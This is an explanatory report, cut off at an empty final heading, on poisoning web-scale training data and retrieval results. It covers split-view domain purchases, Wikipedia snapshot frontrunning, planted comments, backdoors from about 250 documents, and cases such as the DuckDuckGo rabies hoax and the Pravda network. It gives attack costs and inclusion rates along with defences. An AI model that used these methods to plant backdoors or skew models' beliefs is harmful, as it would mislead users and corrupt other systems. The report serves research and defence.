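# Data poisoning of web-scale training corpora and the weighing of repeated claims in crowdsourced data

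## How web text becomes training data

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing an enormous amount of existing text, called the training corpus. Most of the corpus comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish, so it includes false statements along with true ones. Many are honest mistakes, but others come from data poisoning, the practice of deliberately placing or changing data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants.

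Repetition makes the problem harder. A statement that appears on a thousand pages may rest on a thousand separate observations or on one that everyone else copied, and the page count is the same either way. Anyone who works with crowdsourced data, meaning data from many mostly unvetted people, has to decide how much weight to give a repeated statement. Both data poisoning and the weighing of repeated claims depend on how a web page gets into a model's training data.

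### From web page to model

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves a copy of each page it reaches. A page from a local newspaper's site might include an article about a bridge closing for repairs, a menu, some advertising and a dozen reader comments. Some developers run their own crawlers, but open projects mostly start from the archives of the Common Crawl Foundation, which releases a new crawl nearly every month. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, separate sites), all gathered within two weeks. Site owners can block crawlers, so even an archive of this size holds only part of the web.

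Companies disclose little about what they do with such pages next, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the whole procedure for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory started with 104 Common Crawl archives, reaching to the end of 2024, and reduced them to a corpus called Dolma 3.

Software first extracts the running text from each page and discards the code and menus. For the bridge article, the extracted text will usually include the comments. Fairly crude rules then drop pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages full of symbols, repeated lines or stock spam phrases. A language classifier keeps only the pages in English.

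Removing duplicates takes three passes. The first deletes exact copies of a document. The second finds near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers, and keeps the most recently crawled version. The third removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (about 80 words) across documents, leaving at least one copy of each.

| Stage of the Dolma 3 web data | Documents left (billions) |
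|---|---|
| Common Crawl archives | 252.6 |
| After spam, length and language filters | 38.8 |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 |
| Web documents in the final training mix | 3.15 |

Much of this shrinkage removes only repeat copies, since crawlers revisit the same pages month after month. For the final reduction, Ettinger and colleagues sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 tiers by an automatic quality score, and chose how much to draw from each of the 480 bins. In their example, the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% is included seven times. A sentence can therefore occur considerably more or less often in training than on the web.

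Pretraining, the long first stage of training, uses this mix. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. This repeats across the corpus. The Olmo 3 mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, about 76% from Common Crawl pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from code and most of the rest from mathematics.

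After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on smaller, selected datasets. Olmo 3 first went through a middle stage of 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, and questions with answers, then a short stage on long documents. Fine-tuning came last and used example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for completing tasks. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the two stages that followed took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and fine-tuning took about nine days.

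### Address lists and snapshots

Many groups often use a dataset that another group built. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of distributing such datasets. In one, the publisher releases only a list of web addresses, each with a label or caption, and each user downloads the content separately. LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images, is distributed this way. Distributing the images themselves would mean transferring several hundred terabytes and could raise copyright and privacy problems.

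The weakness is that a picture can change between the publisher's visit and the user's. A user who comes a year later gets whatever the address returns that day. The site's owner may have replaced the picture, or a stranger may have bought the domain name after the owner let it lapse. The caption on the list stays the same. Publishers can guard against this by adding a cryptographic hash for each file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined added such checks after the researchers warned them. Pictures with harmless edits, such as resizing, also fail the check.

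The other method is the snapshot, in which the publisher copies a site's content at a set time and everyone downloads the same copy. Common Crawl's archives are snapshots. The Wikimedia Foundation also releases complete copies of Wikipedia and its sister sites every month, according to its *Wikimedia Downloads*; until early 2026 it made some of them twice a month. A snapshot avoids the problem of shifting addresses, but it also preserves whatever was on the page at the time. Carlini and colleagues note that Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before they do so keeps the vandalised text permanently.

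Snapshots also stay in use for a long time. The Wikipedia text in Dolma 3 dates from March 2023, although the models trained on it appeared in late 2025. That copy therefore lacks any correction an editor made in the summer of 2023.

### Which parts strangers can write

Outsiders can add text to much of what a crawler saves. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens by page type. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the corpus, user reviews 1.9%, and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. Personal blogs, which anyone can start, made up another 22.9%.

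Those figures probably understate how open the web is, because the classifier gives each page a single type. A news article with a few comments beneath it counts as a news article. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive for signs of known commenting systems and found them on 3.4%. A later filter removes most of the comments posted there, but some get through.

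Document counts are a poor guide to a source's influence on a model. Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the Dolma 3 pool, but synthetic question-and-answer data derived from it supplied 3% of the tokens in the 100-billion-token middle stage of Olmo 3's training. A similar set derived from the discussion site Reddit supplied 5.9%. Developers like these sources because they are dense with explanations and answers, so text from unvetted contributors can gain weight as training goes on.

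People also write text specifically for the later stages of training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources of data: the public internet, material from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Paid workers may write example answers or mark which of two answers is better. The developer can choose these workers, unlike the people who write the public web, but they contribute to a much smaller body of data, so a careless or dishonest worker can account for a larger share of it.

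### Why quality filters do not check truth

Ettinger and colleagues drew their training mix from a pool of 9.97 billion documents containing 9.31 trillion tokens. Spending one second on each document would take about 316 years without breaks. Carlini and colleagues call manual curation at web scale infeasible, and developers have mostly accepted going without it because models tolerate a lot of random error in their data. Deliberate errors are more dangerous because an attacker can aim many examples at the same target.

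Software sorts web pages by quality, but its scores don't measure accuracy. Wettig and colleagues compared two leading quality filters. FineWeb-Edu is a small model that predicts how educational a larger model would rate a page. DCLM-fasttext scores how closely a page's words and word pairs resemble a reference collection, mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The Dolma 3 filter is the same type of filter as DCLM-fasttext. Ettinger and colleagues trained it using chatbot conversations and answers to "explain it simply" questions as examples of good text, and ordinary web pages as examples of the rest.

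Neither approach checks whether a statement is true. Changing the year in a clear, well-organised paragraph about a treaty leaves nearly every word the same, so the score should hardly change. A true but badly written forum post may score lower than a fluent false one.

The filters are still useful. In small models that Wettig and colleagues trained, average accuracy over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 51.6% without a quality filter to 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 55.1% with DCLM-fasttext. Text that helps a model answer such questions is presumably more accurate on average than text that does not. But any particular sentence may still be false, and the filters do not reliably exclude unvetted writers. FineWeb-Edu roughly halved the share of comment sections, while DCLM-fasttext raised it by half and more than tripled the share of question-and-answer forums. A footnote in *Dolma*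 (2024), the paper on an earlier corpus of the same name, states that the term "quality filter" "does not appropriately describe the outcome of filtering a dataset".

### Training and retrieval

If a museum moves its weekly closing day from Monday to Tuesday, a model trained only on text from before the change will probably keep answering "Monday" until someone retrains it. With a web search tool, the same model can fetch the museum's page when a visitor asks and answer "Tuesday". Fetching documents when a question is asked is called retrieval, and it leaves the model unchanged because it involves no training.

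OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, for material that may go into training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search results. A site's owner can allow either and block the other. If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so one false page can affect answers through both training and search.

After a page is corrected, retrieval picks up the correction once the search system has a fresh copy. But a model that has already trained on the old text keeps whatever it learned, and it has no file of sources to amend. OpenAI writes in *Approach to data and AI* that models "don't store data like a database".

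### Claims, reports and origins

A news agency sends a reporter to a protest march. She counts 4,000 people and files a story, which ten newspapers print. The claim is that 4,000 people marched, and it is true or false no matter who makes it. Each newspaper article is a report, a document that states the claim. All ten reports have the same origin, the reporter's count, where their information ultimately comes from.

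If the agency's reporter miscounted, all ten newspapers repeat her error. They count as copies here because each took the claim from an earlier report without checking it, even if an editor reworded the story. An eleventh newspaper that sent its own reporter would add a second origin. Its article and the agency's would be independent reports if their errors were unrelated, but they might not be if, for example, both reporters relied on the same police estimate.

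Deduplication deals with part of this. It reduces ten identical texts to one but may leave more than one of ten near-copies. Ettinger and colleagues searched for near-copies separately within each of 32 portions of the data, so two versions in different portions could both survive. The rewritten story passes as a new document. A model may therefore train several times on a single count. Provenance, the record of where a text came from and what happened to it on the way, would reveal the connection, but a newspaper that drops the agency's credit line removes the only trace of it visible in the text.

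## Poisoning, honest error and manipulated search answers

Data poisoning means adding or altering data in order to change how a model trained on it behaves. The reporter who miscounted the marchers made an honest mistake, but someone who invented the march so that language models would learn about it would have been poisoning the data. The text need not be false. A firm that fills the web with accurate praise of its own product, so that future models will recommend it, is also poisoning the data.

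### The three aims

In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds documents P to the corpus D that a developer would have collected anyway. Training on D and P together gives a different model from training on D alone. The attacker chooses P, within the limits of what they can plant, to maximize some score of the model trained on both. The attacker's aim determines what this score measures.

An attacker who wants to degrade a model tries to raise its error rate on ordinary tasks. This usually takes a lot of bad data, because the clean text on most subjects far outweighs whatever one person can add. This kind of attack is also the easiest to notice, since developers test general ability all the time.

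A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker wants the model to behave normally otherwise, so the developer's usual tests miss the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger. The attacker has to teach the model only one narrow association, and researchers have planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents.

Belief manipulation aims to make a model favour a claim or product whenever a user asks about the subject, without any trigger. For example, an attacker might want the model to name a certain antivirus program as the best. Unlike a backdoor, this affects ordinary users who have no connection with the attacker. General tests will probably miss it too, because few of them ask about any one product.

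### Hoaxes, spam and one-sided coverage

People often write false text for reasons unrelated to models. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, recall an editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on the Chinese Wikipedia, which went unexposed for more than a decade. This was not data poisoning, because the editor was deceiving readers, but any model trained on a copy from those years could have learned the invented history. They also mention that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. No attacker was involved in that error, which came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

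Spammers want clicks or higher search rankings, and any harm their pages do to a model is a side effect. Coverage can be one-sided because most of the people who write about a subject share a view. A model trained on their pages may lean toward that view even if each page is sincere and accurate.

The imbalance becomes poisoning when someone creates it to influence a model. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a likely example. The website of a fake American think tank published more than half a million words in nine days, including a hundred unsigned "reports". According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. *The Guardian* described the project as an effort to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments.

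If that was the purpose, the project was attempted belief manipulation, whether or not it worked. The column's warning that companies forever keep whatever their chatbots take in, and that it becomes training data, is too strong. Developers' filters discard most of what crawlers collect, so a page on a new site may well never reach a corpus.

Marketing is harder to classify. Companies now pay for "answer engine optimisation", writing and placing text so that AI systems mention a brand. Robbie Ford, a lecturer at Monash University, said in *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) that the same activity "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective. Under the definition used here, it is poisoning if the marketer is trying to change what models learn. But most such work seems to aim at search results, which change much faster.

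### Telling training from retrieval

News coverage tends to use "poisoning" both for false text in a training corpus and for false text that a chatbot finds while answering a question. A few checks help distinguish the two. If an answer links to the false page, it probably came from retrieval. If the false claim is newer than the model, the model cannot have learned it in training. The best check is to ask again with web search switched off, because a false answer that persists must have another source, most likely the model's training.

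In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an answer falsely stating that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited an article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News story. The claim came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members post absurd falsehoods and pretend to believe them. In one post, Vice-President JD Vance had infected Trump with a bite meant to confer superpowers. According to AdNews, the group began in January and had 46,000 followers by August.

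Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) calls WKNA49 a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI. WKNA49's article was a copy of the Reddit story, and the ABC story did not support the claim. The two citations therefore provided only one source for the claim, the joke on Reddit.

The false claim that Trump had died came from retrieval. DuckDuckGo explains in its help pages that the feature, Search Assist, writes short answers from web pages it has just found. The timing also fits. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, lists the outside models that the company uses, and at least two of them, Claude 4.5 Haiku and gpt-oss-120b, came out in 2025, before anyone had written about a death in June 2026. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature,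 and it fixed the result. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) mislabels the incident as data poisoning in its headline.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the answer. A screenshot published by the news site Futurism shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes he died. Few pages other than those telling the story would match those words.

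The evidence is thinner for Dark Sourcery, a scam campaign that Israeli researchers exposed in September 2026. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes how ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search sent people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks, including one posing as Lufthansa. Retrieval is a likelier explanation than poisoned training data. Gizmodo covered an earlier campaign, uncovered by the security company Aurascape, in which fake support numbers turned up in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, both of which search the web for answers. Scammers also have reason to prefer retrieval, since a phone number may stop working long before the next model comes out. This is an inference from how the products work, and testing the same chatbots with search switched off would settle it.

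### The Cornell experiment

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech built the route themselves, so there is no doubt about it. They studied deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a long answer with citations. They gave three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or finding a good restaurant. Sites where users write the content, mainly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. The same few pages kept appearing when the researchers reworded a question.

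The researchers then put software between each system and its search engine. Whenever a chosen page came up, the software added about 13 words to its search snippet, recommending an invented product or business. The researchers posted nothing on the real web.

| Share of runs (%) | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered page came up in the search | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
| Answer named the invented product, all runs | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
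| Answer named it, counting only runs where the page came up | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |

The bottom row gives the paper's best-known figure, 38% to 51%. Across all runs the rate was 22% to 37%, which is still high for one altered page. The systems named an invented product only when the altered page had come up, so the added text was clearly the cause. When they read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, they named the product in 18% to 31% of all runs.

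A separate test used 460 questions about medical supplements, most of which lack US regulatory approval. The altered text came up in 99 runs, and the answers to 46 questions (10%) recommended a compound that does not exist.

These results may not carry over to the best current products, because all three systems wrote their answers with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The results also varied by topic. STORM never recommended the invented cryptocurrency, even when the altered page came up, but always recommended the invented roadside-assistance service. The researchers did not attack commercial systems, because that would have meant posting false text publicly. They also did not test how long such a comment would stay up before Reddit's moderators removed it. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations they counted from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's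 equivalent.

Similar campaigns are already under way outside the laboratory. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that the Reddit group r/biohackers banned all discussion of peptides because companies selling them had flooded it with inauthentic posts. The ban also silenced members with real experience of the substances. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they blocked eight large user-written sites. This stopped attacks through those sites but reduced the number of pages Co-STORM used per question from 12.5 to 10.2. The score from an automatic grader fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the researchers doubt that the grader can measure the loss of first-hand advice.

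### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads the sites. In early 2025 the project suggested that the intended audience might be AI systems, and called the practice "LLM grooming", after large language models.

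NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the idea in March 2025. Its staff chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each one to ten chatbots as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 responses, about 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no answer. Fifty-six responses, or 12%, linked to Pravda articles. NewsGuard concluded that the network had "infected" Western chatbots.

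Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, in most cases with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. The references clustered around narrow questions that few reliable outlets had covered, a gap the researchers call a data void. They argued that if the network had changed the models, its claims should also have appeared in answers on subjects with plenty of good coverage.

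The two studies differ much more on repeated falsehoods (33% and 5%) than on links (12% and 8%). NewsGuard's choice of questions probably explains much of the gap on falsehoods. It picked claims that the network was already pushing, and two of its three phrasings steered the chatbot towards the false answer, so its figure is closer to a stress test result than to what an ordinary user would see. The second study used only 13 questions, and a different set could have given a noticeably different rate.

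Neither study shows that the network changed what any model learned. Links to Pravda articles suggest retrieval, as does a later NewsGuard audit. In that audit, from August 2025, chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, while refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard connected the change to chatbots' growing use of web search.

The two explanations are also compatible. A data void explains why a chatbot cites a Pravda page, but somebody published that page, perhaps so that chatbots would cite it. Alyukov and colleagues better explain how the answers arise. They do not show that the network's operators aren't trying to influence training data, and the volume of text the network publishes leaves that possibility open.

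### What intent changes

Two identical pages have the same effect on a model trained on them, whatever their authors intended. Intent still matters because it affects which false pages people write and where they put them.

Suppose 30 volunteers copy a date of birth from a faded register and 18 get it wrong. If the mistakes are honest, they will probably scatter, with perhaps three or four people settling on any one wrong date, so the true date will still be the most common answer, with 12 votes. If the 18 agreed on a false date beforehand, that date will be the most common instead. Honest mistakes can also cluster, for instance if a smudge makes a 3 look like an 8, but someone who wants to mislead can make sure the false answers match.

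Attackers also respond to defences. A filter that catches 95% of honest mistakes this year will probably catch a similar share next year, because nobody rewrites an honest mistake to get it past a filter. An attacker, however, can keep changing the text until it gets through. A filter's success against past errors is therefore weak evidence that it will stop a deliberate attack.

Some earlier attacks on retrieval systems used computer-optimised strings of words that read like gibberish, so defenders began discarding text that was unusually hard for a language model to predict. In the Cornell study, Zhang and colleagues tried this on 300 altered extracts and 300 ordinary ones. The planted text was more predictable than real Reddit writing, so the filter would have thrown out genuine comments first. Even when reversed to flag the more predictable text, the best of three such detectors told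 the altered extract from the ordinary one in only about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Intent also affects how people should respond to a false page. An editor can correct a contributor who made a mistake and expect the correction to last, whereas a determined attacker will come back under another name. But motives are hard to establish from text alone, and text written with a harmless motive can still do harm. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against r/poisonai "because it is clearly satire". The satire is clear to anyone who visits the group, but it was no longer clear once WKNA49 had published the joke as news.

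### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly, as a protest against companies that train on their work without permission or payment. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes the goal as feeding future systems misleading material until they become less useful. The case for poisoning is that writers and artists have few other options. They can ask crawlers to stay away, but a crawler's operator can ignore the request, and few individuals can afford to sue. If scraped data might be poisoned, companies take a greater risk by using it and have more reason to pay for licensed copies.

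That argument is strongest for tools that affect only those who take the work. Nightshade, which Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago presented in 2023, makes changes to an artist's pictures that people can barely see but that teach image generators trained on them wrong associations. The researchers proposed it as a last defence against scrapers that ignore requests not to scrape, and it does not harm developers who respect those requests.

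False statements on a public forum are much less selective, because anyone can come across them and a search tool may repeat them to someone who has never heard of the protest. The rabies story did very little harm to the developers the group objects to. It hit DuckDuckGo, which, as Dellinger points out, uses other companies' models and had been gaining users by promoting a search engine without AI.

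Protesters can fairly reply that the story was too silly to hurt anyone, and that a system that repeats it deserves ridicule. That defence does not cover false advice about medicines or emergency numbers, which could harm the person who asked the question. It is also unclear whether the protest puts much pressure on developers. Ford thinks they will tolerate some poison for the sake of everything else they get from Reddit, such as its vocabulary and jargon.

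## Whether planted text reaches the training set

Protest posts and propaganda can change what a model learns only if they get into a training corpus, and most web text never does. A crawler has to save the page while the planted text is still there, and the text then has to get through extraction and filtering.

The inclusion probability, p, is the chance that text planted on a web page gets through all of these steps. An attacker who plants text on N pages can expect about N × p of them to end up in the corpus. If p is one in a thousand, 50,000 pages would yield about 50.

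Researchers studying poisoning used to add bad examples to a training set themselves and measure the effect on the model. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues instead studied how an outsider could get such examples into the set, and found two situations in which an attacker's success depends very little on luck.

### Addresses that change hands

The publishers of LAION-400M and COYO-700M distribute each dataset as a list of web addresses for several hundred million captioned images, so anyone who buys a lapsed domain name on the list can replace the images hosted there. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the curator and the user who later downloads the images see different content.

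At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains for $60 to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Older lists of image links are more exposed. In PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs from 2010, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, from 2022. Even a new list contains some expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on its release day an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

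The attack affects only people who download the images after an attacker buys the domain. To find out whether anyone still did, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on those domains. By this strict standard, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a private test, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the total) and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time.

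The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method in a real attack. In a dataset for which they still had the original images, only one domain had both a new owner and different images, and it belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements at every address. They also found no attacks in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a sample of the domains with altered images.

Cryptographic hashes stop split-view poisoning almost completely if the publisher computes them before the attack. After the warning, maintainers added hashes to six datasets, four from LAION and two from Conceptual Captions. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still lacked them.

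Users also have to check the hashes. FaceScrub and PubFig already had them, but among the six most popular download programs for each dataset, only one checked them. The researchers therefore added a checking option to img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they logged.

The main drawback of checking images against their original hashes is lost data. Of the 3.3 million images in one Conceptual Captions set from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, although site owners had probably just resized or re-encoded most of them. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep those images, but an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's.

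In 2023, LAION, the non-profit behind the datasets of that name, computed hashes for its images in response to the poisoning study. That December, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images, and LAION withdrew the dataset. LAION (2024) also used the hashes to remove 2,236 links, comparing them with lists from child-protection organisations so that it didn't have to open any of the links. However, LAION computed the hashes after it had collected the addresses, so an image that someone swapped in between would have received a valid hash.

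### Edits that a snapshot catches

Editors undo most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, so a false edit made at a random moment is unlikely to end up in a snapshot. But the snapshot program worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. In an attack they call frontrunning, someone edits the article shortly before that time, and the false text needs to survive only briefly.

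An attacker who edits earlier is less likely to miss the snapshot but gives other editors longer to undo the change. Judging from 18 months of edit records, about a third of reversions took more than an hour. Allowing for errors in their predictions, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. The figure was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they studied, with a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict, and corpora in languages other than English tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

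The researchers calculated these figures from past records and made no edits themselves. The calculations ignore Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users, which would stop anyone long before they changed hundreds of thousands of articles. These obstacles matter much less to someone trying to change a single article, who could also try again if the edit were reverted.

Wikipedia could defend its snapshots by copying articles in random order. If editors take an average time d to undo a bad edit, and the whole snapshot takes time T, an edit made at a random point has roughly a 1 − d/T chance of disappearing before the copy. If d is 2.5 hours and T is 24 hours, the chance is about 90%. An attacker who keeps restoring the false text would have a better chance of getting it into the snapshot.

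Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections made in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the surviving vandalism to about a fifth. It would barely inconvenience the snapshot's users. But Wikipedia would have to accept late changes only from trusted editors, since an attacker could otherwise use the extra day to delete true text.

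Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but it is unclear whether the organisation has changed its procedure. The US National Security Agency and allied agencies recommended both defences in *AI Data Security* (2025), which still described the snapshot times as known in advance.

Developers may be able to filter out planted text themselves, without waiting for Wikipedia to act. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so a developer could take an old snapshot and drop any passage that editors removed soon after the snapshot was taken. This should work even for the March 2023 text in Dolma 3, but it would not have caught a long-lived hoax such as the invented Russian history on the Chinese Wikipedia.

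### Comments on ordinary pages

On the rest of the web, an attacker cannot know which pages a crawler will visit or which ones the filters will keep. Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for text planted in comment sections by splitting it into three parts:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that got through the earlier steps. The researchers call the method HALFLIFE. They took pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and, in their own copies, replaced the comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran these pages through the extraction program and filters used for Dolma 3.

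| Step | Share that passes (%) | Share of all crawled pages left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9 | 2.4 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8 | 0.70 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4 | 0.28 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1 | 0.13 |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. A crawled page therefore has about a 0.13% chance, or one in 750, of reaching the training set.

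Most of these losses are unrelated to the planted text. The filters judge whole pages, so they usually keep or remove a comment along with the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed somewhat more often, at 7.2%, but the researchers found that the planted text made no significant difference to extraction or quality filtering.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison gives an idea of how much of the web strangers can write on, but it assumes an attacker who comments on every page that has a comment section, which would be about 73 million pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive. The percentages also measure different things, since the comment figure is a share of crawled pages and the Wikipedia figure is a share of the documents left after filtering.

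A much smaller campaign might be enough to plant a backdoor, which in experiments has taken as few as 250 documents. If 0.13% of planted pages reach the training set, an attacker would need to post about 190,000 pages to get 250 included. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could produce that many.

However, the 190,000 pages are drawn at random from the crawl, and nearly 97% of them have no comment section, so an attacker would skip those. For pages that do have comments, the inclusion probability is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%, so roughly 6,300 successful comments would be enough.

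Other factors make the attack harder. The 3.4% includes pages where only registered users can post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% accepted comments without an account. If the same share applied to the main sample, the overall probability of inclusion for an attacker who never registered would be about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. The researchers also posted nothing on live sites, so they could not measure how many comments spam filters and moderators would delete before a crawler arrived.

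The result of a real campaign would also be less predictable than an average suggests, because the pages' chances of inclusion are linked. A single change to the extraction program could remove every planted comment, and a new blocklist entry could remove a whole site. If the chances were independent, at 0.13% for each of 190,000 pages, the number included would nearly always fall between about 220 and 280.

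Dolma 3's pipeline keeps only English text, so the estimate is weak evidence about other languages. Graf and colleagues expect the risk to be greater in languages with less text online, where the same number of planted comments makes up a larger share of the available text.

### Planted pages found in a real corpus

Some website owners already serve planted text to AI crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced what happened to text from crawler tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless series of linked pages of generated nonsense, and from Poison Fountain, a service that supplies text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors.

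The team checked eight web addresses where Reddit users said such tools were running. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three of them. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the rest came from two tarpits. The other five addresses had contributed nothing, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because its text appeared only after a browser had run the page's code.

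The researchers searched part of FineWeb, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, to see whether any planted text had got further. The two 2025 crawls they examined contained 36 pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes, and FineWeb had kept one, which includes the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". When the researchers ran archived Nepenthes pages through their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3% passed, which would predict about one page in 36. The single page found is consistent with that rate but cannot confirm it.

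They also tested how much Poison Fountain text would survive the filters used to build three open corpora. They compared this text with unfiltered Common Crawl pages and with genuine technical documentation, which much of the Poison Fountain text imitates.

| Share that survives (%) | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8 | 13.0 | 0.1 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 15.3 | 8.7 | 0.2 |
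| Genuine technical documentation | 55.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The poisoned text was about 500 times as likely to survive C4's filters as DCLM-baseline's. C4 and FineWeb kept it more often than they kept ordinary crawled pages, mainly because only 28% of those pages were in English. DCLM-baseline's filters rejected nearly everything, including almost 99% of a sample of pages that FineWeb had already accepted, so the poisoned text's low survival rate there does not mean that they detected the errors.

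The filters used for the StarCoder2 models passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Reviewers who checked a sample by hand found errors in 66.5% of the poisoned code before filtering and 65.2% of what remained afterwards, so the filters barely changed the error rate. However, StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned files there.

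These tests used whole pages and files, so the percentages do not apply directly to comments. But the results suggest that the 0.13% Graf and colleagues reported for one open pipeline could be far too high or too low for another. The companies behind the most widely used models do not publish their filters, and their crawlers may visit different pages from Common Crawl's.

### Advertisements and rewriting

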